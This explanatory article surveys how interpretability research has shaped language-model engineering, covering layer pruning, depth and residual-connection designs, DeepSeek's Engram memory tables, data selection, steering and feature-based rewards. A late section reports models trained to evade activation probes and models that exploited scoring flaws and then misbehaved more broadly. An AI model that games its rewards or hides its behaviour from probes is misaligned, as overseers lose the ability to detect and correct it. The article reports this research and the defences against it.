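Healing restores some of what pruning destroys, but Gromov and colleagues used little text for it. Companies that build small models for sale or release retrain for much longer, and they usually combine this with distillation. The smaller model, called the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities $p$ that the original model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token:

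$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} p_j^{\text{teacher}} \ln\frac{p_j^{\text{teacher}}}{p_j^{\text{student}}}$$

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for the next token, which might be 60% for "car", 30% for "vehicle" and almost nothing for "banana". These probabilities contain more information than the actual next token, which is all that ordinary training uses, so the student needs fewer tokens to learn.

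NVIDIA's Minitron models of 2024 are the best-known example. NVIDIA started from a Nemotron model with 15 billion parameters and made versions with 8 and 4 billion. It ranked neurons, attention heads and other parts by importance, computed from activations on a small sample of text. It then deleted the lowest-ranked parts, compared several candidate shapes after brief retraining, and trained the best one by distillation from the original model. When NVIDIA later applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, it made one 4-billion-parameter model by removing layers and another by narrowing them. The narrower model was more accurate but slower. Men and colleagues had inferred from their ShortGPT results that models are more redundant in depth than in width, but this comparison suggests that the inference doesn't hold after retraining.

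Meta used the same combination for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter text models in Llama 3.2. It pruned them from Llama 3.1 8B and used the output probabilities of the 8B and 70B models as extra training targets.

Interpretability deserves only a little credit for these models. The importance scores measure internals, but they are generic. Ranking neurons by activation size, for example, works the same way whatever the neurons do. NVIDIA also chose the final shapes by search. Pruning by such scores has a much longer history, since Yann LeCun and colleagues published a method in 1989 for estimating which weights a network can lose. Distillation requires no knowledge of internals.

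### Unused depth as a training defect

Gromov and colleagues concluded that either shallow layers hold most of a model's knowledge or current training doesn't make proper use of the deep ones. If the second explanation is right, pruning leaves the underlying problem in place, and it would be better to train models whose deep layers do more.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, took this view and cited both pruning papers as evidence. They blamed pre-normalization, which normalizes each layer's input, for much the same reason as Men and colleagues. As the residual stream grows, each deep layer can change it less, so the layer passes its input through nearly unaltered. To test this, they trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalize. With pre-normalization, most layers after the first could be removed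 with little loss. With post-normalization, which normalizes after the addition, the early layers were the dispensable ones. Post-normalization therefore did not remove the redundancy, and models using it failed to train at 250 million parameters and above.

Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps pre-normalization and divides the normalized input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$:

$$\text{LN}_l(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)$$

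It adds no parameters and slows the growth of the residual stream. The table gives their perplexities. Scaled initialization is a common technique that starts some weights at smaller values in deeper models.

| Parameters | Pre-normalization | With scaled initialization | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 26.04 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | – | 18.20 |
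| 1 billion | 17.02 | – | 15.71 |

LayerNorm Scaling's gain over scaled initialization, the fairer baseline, was only 0.3 to 0.6 points in the two smallest models. The gain was larger in a separate test of a model with 1 billion parameters, where perplexity fell from 19.30 to 17.28. At 7 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling lowered the training loss from 2.69 to 2.50 compared with plain pre-normalization.

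The gains may be real even if the explanation is wrong. Dividing the input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$ shrinks it by a factor of 8 at layer 64 and not at all at layer 1, which is an odd way to strengthen deep layers. Sun and colleagues found that removing deep layers hurt their modified 130-million-parameter model more than the ordinary one. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports no improvement in the use of depth on three other diagnostics, in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. If anything, the method concentrated computation in earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their depth more.

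Depth is another problem. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which tested a rival method on models with up to 512 layers, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned for each method. LayerNorm Scaling has had some adoption, for instance in *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small language models.

Similar layers may also be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. Removing one of 80 such layers would then have little effect, but removing 40 would make the model measurably worse, which is consistent with the steady rise in loss in the pruning experiments. Adding layers would therefore improve a model but use parameters inefficiently.

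### New residual connections

A more radical proposal replaces the addition itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a team at Moonshot, argue that adding up all layer outputs with equal weight makes the hidden state grow and dilutes each layer's contribution. They also cite the success of layer pruning as a sign that something is wrong. In their design, the input to layer $l$ is a weighted mix of the outputs $v_i$ of all earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula as

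$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l^\top\,\text{norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(q_l^\top\,\text{norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

where $v_0$ is the token's starting vector and $q_l$ is a learned query for the layer. In an ordinary transformer every weight would be 1. Here, layer 41 can take 60% of its input from layer 12 if that is what it needs, instead of receiving layer 12's output as one term among 41.

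Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so the practical version, Block Attention Residuals, adds up outputs within blocks of layers and attends only to the block totals. According to the Kimi Team's summary, this version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, Attention Residuals raised scores on MMLU from 73.5 to 74.6, on a set of maths problems from 53.5 to 57.1, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so part of that gain may be noise.

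Moonshot used the design in Kimi K3, and others have adopted it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses the block version, with each block spanning four transformer layers.

In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs on equal terms, training each with about 400 million parameters and tuning the learning rate for each design. They varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. They also tested pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models, checking whether skipping the earlier layer changes the later one's output by more than 45% and whether swapping the two changes the loss by more than 15%. Hyper-connections, an older alternative in the table, keep several residual streams in parallel and learn how to mix them.

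| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Pairs with a strong effect when skipped | Pairs that can't be swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-normalization | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention Residuals, full version | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

With the number of parameters fixed, ordinary models got worse as they became deeper, as did most designs that change only the normalization. Models with either of the two new kinds of connection improved with depth, even at 70 layers. At 32 layers, perplexity was about 8% lower with hyper-connections than with ordinary pre-normalization. But removing any one of the later layers from a model with hyper-connections usually did only modest harm, as in an ordinary model. So the fact that a layer can be removed with little harm is an imperfect sign that a model isn't benefiting from its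 depth.

The versions that large models use did less well in this test. Block Attention Residuals did best at 20 layers, with a loss of 2.715, which rose to 2.730 at 32 layers. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason by examining the mixing weights. Until the first block is complete, the layers put almost no weight on one another's outputs and instead keep using the token's starting vector. In the 32-layer model, this affected the first 8 layers. A constrained form of hyper-connections, related to the design in DeepSeek V4, did best at 24 layers. Its parallel streams had become nearly identical.

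There is a stronger case that internal analysis led to Attention Residuals than to the pruned models, because the design addresses a problem found by measuring how layers contribute. However, Sun and colleagues list several papers from 2018 and 2019 that had already connected each layer to more than the one before it, so the diagnosis revived an existing idea. Deep, narrow models also need more computation and memory to run. Going from 16 to 70 layers at the same parameter count raised the computation for a 4,096-token prompt from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the KV cache.

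## Entity recognition in early layers and DeepSeek's Engram memory

Pruning experiments mostly remove layers from the second half of a network, because skipping an early layer changes nearly everything after it. Early layers also help identify what a multi-token name refers to. In January 2026, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University argued that a large lookup table, called Engram, could do part of this with less computation. DeepSeek has since built Engram into a released model.

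### How a model puts a name together

The finding behind Engram comes from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, who used a model's own ability to write text to decode its internal vectors. One of their examples was the name "Diana, Princess of Wales":

1. They ran Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the name and copied the vector of the last token, "Wales", from one layer.
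2. They gave the model a second prompt, a short list of names with descriptions that ended in a placeholder.
3. They replaced the placeholder's vector with the copied one and let the model write the missing description.

| Layer of the copied vector | What the model described | What it had recognised, in the researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | One of the UK's countries | The country |
| 3 | A European country | The country |
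| 4 | A title that queens hold | The title, but nobody in particular |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | The title, but nobody in particular |
| 6 | Prince Charles's first wife, by name | Diana herself |

The vector for "Wales" takes in words from further back at each stage. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with 200 well-known and 200 obscure names. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar, possibly because traces of the placeholder interfered, so the method can't show exactly where the process ends. The later paper *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports the general picture, reporting that models of every architecture tested join the pieces of a split word mainly in their early layers.

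*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Engram, reprints the Diana example and describes the process as a compute-intensive way to rebuild a fixed lookup table every time the model runs. It also cites a 2025 study by Mingyu Jin and colleagues on the depth at which models acquire concepts.

The common description of feed-forward blocks as memories goes back to a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, which called the patterns a block detects its keys and the content it then supplies its values. Geva later worked on *Patchscopes*, and Damai Dai, who led subsequent work linking particular facts to particular neurons, is also one of Engram's designers. A feed-forward block has to compare each token's vector with all of its keys to find the few that match, whereas no search is needed if the text itself determines the row number.

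### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram retrieves a vector for the last few tokens at every position in the text:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two separate sequences.
3. A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles token numbers, converts each sequence into a row number in a table of learned vectors.
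4. Engram joins the retrieved vectors into one memory vector $e_t$.

Engram needs hashing because about 99,000 distinct tokens allow nearly 10 billion pairs and about $10^{15}$ triples, too many for each to have its own row. Unrelated sequences therefore sometimes share a row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, since two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others.

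A phrase always retrieves the same rows, whatever the rest of the text is about. A gate therefore adjusts how much of the memory enters the residual stream:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h_t)^\top\,\text{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \alpha_t\,W_V e_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the token's current vector, $d$ is its length, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices that make a key and a value from the memory. RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its entries have a typical size of 1. Leaving aside any learned scaling, the fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. With $d$ = 2,560, slight agreement with the context is enough to open the gate, since a similarity of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, while −0.05 gives 0.07.

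Engram can't look up the whole name in its motivating example, "Diana, Princess of Wales". If each word and the comma is one token, the lookup at "Wales" covers "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". That gives the model about what the table shows at layer 5, and attention still has to bring in "Diana".

In a 12-layer test model with 3 billion parameters, the validation loss was 1.808 without Engram and 1.770 with one module at layer 2, the best single position. Cheng and colleagues explain the choice of layer 2 as a compromise. An early module can replace more of the work of assembling phrases, but the gate needs context from at least one round of attention. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

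Placing the module after the first layer also makes it practical to store its table in the server's ordinary memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can compute them in advance and fetch the rows while the chip computes layer 1. Storing a 100-billion-parameter table this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%.

### Replacing experts with a table

For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. The first was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The second had fewer feed-forward blocks (experts) and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables.

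| | Experts only | Experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts per layer | 72 | 55 |
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Retrieving several items from a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, which matches the result on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test (60.6 to 64.0). The retrieval score comes from a later stage in which both models trained on texts of 32,000 tokens. An Engram checkpoint with the same pretraining loss as the baseline also scored 97.0, so general improvement in the model doesn't explain the retrieval gain. The score for finding a single item hardly changed (100.0 to 99.3).

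Cheng and colleagues chose the split between experts and tables by testing different ways to divide the parameters not used for a given token, in models with about 10 billion parameters. The loss was lowest with roughly 20% of those parameters in the tables, at 1.7109 compared with 1.7248 for experts alone, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4%.

Alibaba's Qwen team got different results from a similar test, described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The team built gated tables much like Engram's and removed experts to keep the total size constant. The loss was again lowest with 25% of the parameters in tables (1.197, compared with 1.202 without them), but benchmark scores did not clearly improve. MMLU fell from 68.25 to 67.71 and BBH from 65.71 to 65.54.

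The amount of training may explain part of the difference. The Qwen team used 300 training tokens per active parameter, while DeepSeek's comparison used about 69, so tables may mostly help models that have had less time to learn common phrases. However, Cheng and colleagues trained a version with a larger table, and its advantage in loss was still growing at the end of training.

The tables did help in the Qwen experiments when the team added them without removing any experts. This makes the model larger, but the extra parameters add almost no computation and can be stored off the chip.

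### Does Engram free up the early layers?

Cheng and colleagues think Engram improves reasoning because the early layers no longer have to assemble phrases, which in effect makes the network deeper. To check this, they decoded predictions from the models' layers with the logit lens. These were closer to the final prediction in Engram models than in the baseline, especially in the early layers. They also compared the two models' vectors with centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the baseline.

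Both results fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. The second measurement used only the last tokens of names, which is where the table supplies information about the name. Tables of short sequences can also help predict the next token directly, which would improve the early predictions even if the later layers did nothing new. Neither measurement links the change to better reasoning.

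Moving the table is a more direct test. If the benefit comes from relieving the early layers, a table near the end of the network should help much less. The loss in DeepSeek's 12-layer model did get worse as the module moved deeper, but the Qwen team found almost no difference:

| Layer with the table | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.44 |
| 2 | 1.541 | 47.94 |
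| 10 | 1.544 | 46.62 |
| 15 | 1.543 | 47.37 |
| 25 | 1.541 | 47.40 |

The table lowered the loss as much at layer 25 as at layer 2, although a model should have combined the tokens of each name well before layer 25. The benefit in these models must therefore come mostly from something other than help with combining names, probably the extra stored knowledge. The Qwen team chose layer 2 because the software can fetch the table's rows during the first layer.

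Ablations support the idea that the tables store knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's output in the trained model, it kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. They warn that the test exaggerates some of the damage because the model never ran without its tables in training, and they draw conclusions only from these two extremes.

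In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same to DeepSeek's released model. Its PopQA score fell by 36.8 points from 52.4, and it still wrote well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts. But in the 27-billion-parameter comparison, the model with tables scored only 0.2 points higher on PopQA than the one without, so a model with tables apparently stores facts there that it would otherwise have kept in its experts.

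Like the Diana example, *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) provides evidence that sequences of several tokens matter. It describes a 0.7-billion-parameter model that could use the tables of a 7-billion-parameter model. A control version that looked up single tokens gained nothing from its table.

### Earlier tables

Language models based on counting short word sequences (n-grams) go back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. In 2022 N-Grammer added vectors for such sequences to a transformer, and in 2025 OverEncoding added hashed tables of them at the input. Google's Gemma 3n, also from 2025, has large tables of vectors for single tokens. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge all of these, but criticise earlier work on n-gram tables for lacking comparisons at equal size and computation. They found that OverEncoding gained much less than Engram did from the same amount of memory.

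So the table didn't come from interpretability. The finding about names may have suggested putting the table inside the network, where the gate can use some context, but the need to hide the loading time is also a reason to put it there. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* justifies its tables as a way to add capacity with little overhead. It credits Engram for the gate and several earlier papers for the n-gram tables. *NGM* (2026) lists other lookup memories from about the same time, including one in the model LongCat-Flash-Lite. Engineers would very likely have built something similar without the Diana example, though perhaps not with the same gate.

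### Engram in released models

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in Engram tables. According to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens, using Engram modules at the second and fifteenth of its 40 layers. The team chose these positions to balance memory use during training. It also removed a small convolution that the original design applied after the gate, because the convolution's benefit was too small to justify the extra complexity. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in its own version of the tables.

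Researchers are still changing Engram's design. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that adding hash functions helps only modestly, and that tables sharing parts between sequences of different lengths scale better. *FactorEngram* (2026) describes another form of sharing that outperformed both a plain transformer and Engram overall, in models with 340 million and 1 billion parameters.

The Engram tables occupy 203 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 40% of the model. LMSYS (2026), which develops the serving program SGLang, moved them to ordinary memory on a machine with four Nvidia GB300 chips. This left room for 36% more KV cache at a comparable speed.

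Chen and colleagues found a way to shrink the tables by studying the gates. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 such questions, gates tended to be small for rows storing common phrases and large for rows storing rare names. Rounding errors in a row matter in proportion to its gate, so the usual rule of storing the most frequently used rows more precisely works badly here, and it did worse than choosing lookups at random.

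They also found that rounding the tables to 1 bit per number hardly changes the gates, which had a correlation of at least 0.989 with those computed from the 8-bit originals. Their method therefore keeps a 1-bit copy on the chip, computes the gate from it, and fetches more precise values from ordinary memory only for lookups where the gate is large. This cut the tables' memory on each of eight chips from 23.6 to 3.0 GiB and raised throughput by 11 to 31% compared with keeping the 8-bit tables on the chips. Reading an average of 1.5 bits per number lowered the PopQA score by about one point.

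## Interpretability findings used in training

Engram and most of the designs before it change what a model computes, although gated attention also made training more stable. Researchers have also used knowledge of model internals to choose training text or to change the signal that updates the weights.

### Repeated data and damaged induction heads

Large text collections contain many copies of the same passages. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each to measure the harm from this repetition. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small sample that the model saw many times.

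"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" measured the harm from repetition as a loss of effective size, based on how large a model trained on unique text had to be to reach the same test loss. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up a tenth of the training text, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one half its size. Leaving out that tenth would have done much less harm. The harm was small when the model saw a sample only a few times, or saw a tiny sample thousands of times. It peaked between these extremes, at about the point where the model had memorized the sample.

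Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing repeated data lowers the training loss even though it makes the model worse. Their 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size has about 2.2. If the larger model uses half its capacity to perfectly memorize the repeated tenth of its training data, its average training loss falls to 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98.

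*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* tested models' ability to copy, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most damaging frequency, effective model size fell by a factor of up to 3 on this test and at most 1.15 on ordinary text. The paper also scored attention heads on prefix matching, the attention pattern typical of induction heads. On that score, effective size fell by a factor of about 1.5 on average, although the paper gives 2 in one place.

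The link to induction heads is plausible but incomplete. The heads were disproportionately damaged only when a small share of the data was repeated. In a two-layer model, the researchers couldn't tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

The study by Hernandez and colleagues probably didn't change how developers clean their data. Katherine Lee and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that removing duplicates improves language models, and DeepMind had tested removing exact and near duplicates for its Gopher model. Hernandez and colleagues offer a practical warning sign, a training loss near zero on the repeated text, but an engineer can check this without looking inside the model.

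### Choosing training text by its effect on internals

Retrieval heads, which DuoAttention uses to save memory, can also help select pretraining data. Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionInfluence*, a ByteDance project, scored each document by how much a small model with 1.3 billion parameters needed its retrieval heads to predict it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}}$$

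Hua and colleagues scored each document by how much its loss rises, as a fraction of its normal loss, when they mask the 5% of attention heads that do best on a retrieval test. A document whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 scores 0.2. They added extra copies of the top-scoring fifth of documents, 73 billion tokens, to the full collection of 241 billion. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on this mixture and another on the original collection, for a trillion tokens each.

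The extra copies raised scores by 1.4 to 3.5 points on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, but the average over all the tests rose only from 44.5 to 45.3. The score on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, fell from 70.2 to 68.0. The method needs no labelled data, but the small model has to process the whole collection twice, once with its retrieval heads and once without them.

The usual alternative is a classifier trained on labels from a large model. Hua and colleagues compared their picks with those of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which had already filtered much of the collection. GPT-4o rated both sets as almost equally educational. It found more reasoning in the head-based picks from the mathematics and code sections and slightly less in those from the other two. The main results don't include a model trained on extra copies of the classifier's picks, so they don't show which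 selection method produces the better model.

If the data were evenly mixed, deliberate repetition meant that the 7-billion-parameter model saw each selected document about six times. The curves that Hernandez and colleagues fitted in the Anthropic study, extrapolated to this size, suggest that serious harm would start at roughly 13 repetitions.

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer description of the data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector $x$ from inside a model as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

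$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. The entries of $z$ are called features, and many respond to a recognisable topic or style.

*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used 131,072 such features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose varied fine-tuning examples. Its greedy rule adds an example if it activates a feature that no chosen example has activated yet. A second rule adds an example if its features don't overlap too much with those already covered. The table shows how well Llama-2-13B followed checkable instructions (such as using a keyword three times) after fine-tuning on examples from a set of 70,000.

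| Selection method | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags describing the user's intention | 41.1 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Longest instructions | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Longest responses | 40.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Dissimilar whole vectors | 38.3 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Features, greedy rule | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| Features, overlap rule | 41.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 |

Training on all 70,000 examples gave a score of 52.0. The greedy rule nearly matched that with 3,000 examples but did worse with 5,000, where the researchers also trained for fewer passes. With 5,000 examples, choosing the longest instructions scored less than a point below the greedy rule. Length explains part of the method's success, since the number of active features had a correlation of 0.92 with text length. The selection methods hardly differed on knowledge tests.

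Features can also help find harmful training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) compares them with standard influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each example changes a model's behaviour. The standard method favoured examples with similar wording or form, while the features found examples closer in meaning to the unwanted behaviour. Overall, the gradient-based methods were more robust but needed much more computation.

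### Predicting what preference data will teach

Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used features to predict the side effects of this training. They measured which groups of features were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and checked which features became more active in its output. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes, and 58% when the researchers predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt.

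Training on the data made the model refuse unsafe requests less often and agree too readily with users' speculative physics.

Bhalla and colleagues then compared ways to stop a model from learning such habits. They could filter the data, or subtract a score for the habit from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ is the reading of a feature or probe, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Another option is to add the habit to the model temporarily during training, through its activations or the prompt. Removing individual tokens and subtracting $s$ from the reward worked best against formatting habits such as excessive bold type, generally without reducing accuracy. Token removal worked less well on traits such as overconfidence, which aren't confined to a few words.

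### Steering towards a trait to keep it out

Filtering also removes a wanted skill if the same examples teach both that skill and an unwanted trait, as *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out. Preventive steering keeps the examples. Runjin Chen and colleagues published it with Anthropic in 2025 as part of their work on persona vectors.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to extract a persona vector from a plain description of a trait. Software collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and takes the difference between the two averages:

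$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

During fine-tuning, the engineer adds $c\,v$ to the residual stream at one layer, which pushes the model towards the trait, and removes it afterwards. This reduces how much the model learns the trait, because training changes the weights less when the model already predicts the text well. Suppose an answer contains a flattering word to which the model gives a probability of 5%. The gradient that raises the word's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability, or 0.95. If adding $c\,v$ raises the probability to 90%, the gradient falls to 0.10, so training shifts the weights less towards flattery.

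Preventative persona steering was recommended partly because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using three open models that they trained on data full of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the steering strength. However, steering only partly prevented the traits, which appeared in 89 to 100% of cases without it. They also measured how often harmful requests succeeded after hallucination training, with and without steering.

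| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was welcome because the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, some of them bad. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

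A simpler method has a similar effect without using a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples, then remove it after training. When they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

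*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared steering and prompting in nine set-ups. Both gave a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than two other existing methods, one of which deletes a concept from the activations during training. In three set-ups, no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait, for instance because the model refused. Steering worked in two of these, while prompting was among the worst methods. The paper's own method, which temporarily attaches a small set of weights trained on the unwanted trait, did better than both on average, but with wide margins of error.

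### Rewards from internal features

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which is expensive when someone has to check facts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried reading the score from the model's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labels factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated.
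2. Small probes learn to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.
3. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Other probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring ones.

The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma, but most of the gain came from monitoring and correcting answers as the model wrote them. The trained model alone hallucinated 10% less. The untrained Gemma hallucinated about 31% less with the same monitoring and corrections inserted into its answers, so roughly half of the 58% reduction needs no reinforcement learning.

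Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini as the judge. Using the probes to pick the best of 256 attempted corrections by Gemma gave the right choice nearly 15 percentage points more often than having Gemma grade the attempts in words. The trained model's MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmark scores changed by no more than a point.

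### Can the model learn to distort the signal?

The main objection to such rewards is that a model might learn to change its activations while keeping the bad behaviour, so the developer would also lose the probe as a monitor. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) provides evidence that activations can shift in this way, from models trained by reinforcement learning to evade a fixed probe. The probe's scores fell mainly because of changes in the early layers and near the layer it read. Replacing 5% of new probes' training data with the changed model's outputs was enough for them to detect it.

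Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing the training rewards from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text. The trained model therefore couldn't raise its reward by altering its own activations. It could still learn to write text that fools the probes, but the evidence suggests that it mostly didn't. Gemini found fewer hallucinations in the trained model's ordinary answers, even though they contained about as many factual claims as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6). The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so training doesn't seem to have distorted what they measure.

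Gemini both supplied the probes' training labels and graded the results, so mistakes that Gemini misses could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers audited some by hand. The training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say more optimisation could change the outcome.

### Use by model developers

Alibaba's Qwen team has come closest to using internal features in its own training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and two training methods that use these autoencoders. The first aims to reduce unexpected switches of language, such as Chinese words in an English answer, by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises features for the unwanted language. The second targets endless repetition, which is too rare in ordinary training for the model to learn to avoid it. The team amplifies repetition features to produce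 repetitive examples, which reinforcement learning then penalises.

The language penalty acts directly on the activations, without a frozen copy, so the distortion objection applies to it. *SASFT* (2025) introduced this kind of fine-tuning and measures success by how often the unwanted language appears in the output. Hiding the feature would not by itself lower that rate. *Qwen-Scope* presents both methods as demonstrations, and there is no public confirmation that Alibaba trained a released model with them.

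Inoculation prompting has the best evidence from production training. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used it in production reinforcement learning. Models there had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring and then misbehaved more broadly. The prompts reduced this broader misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, and they don't require access to the model's activations.

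## How much mainstream model engineering has drawn on these findings

Registers, gated attention and inoculation prompting show that interpretability research sometimes changes how developers build and train models. These examples don't show how often this happens, because nobody keeps a matching list of improvements made without interpretability. Citation records and developers' own accounts of complete models are better evidence of how often it happens.

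### Citations and opinions up to 2024

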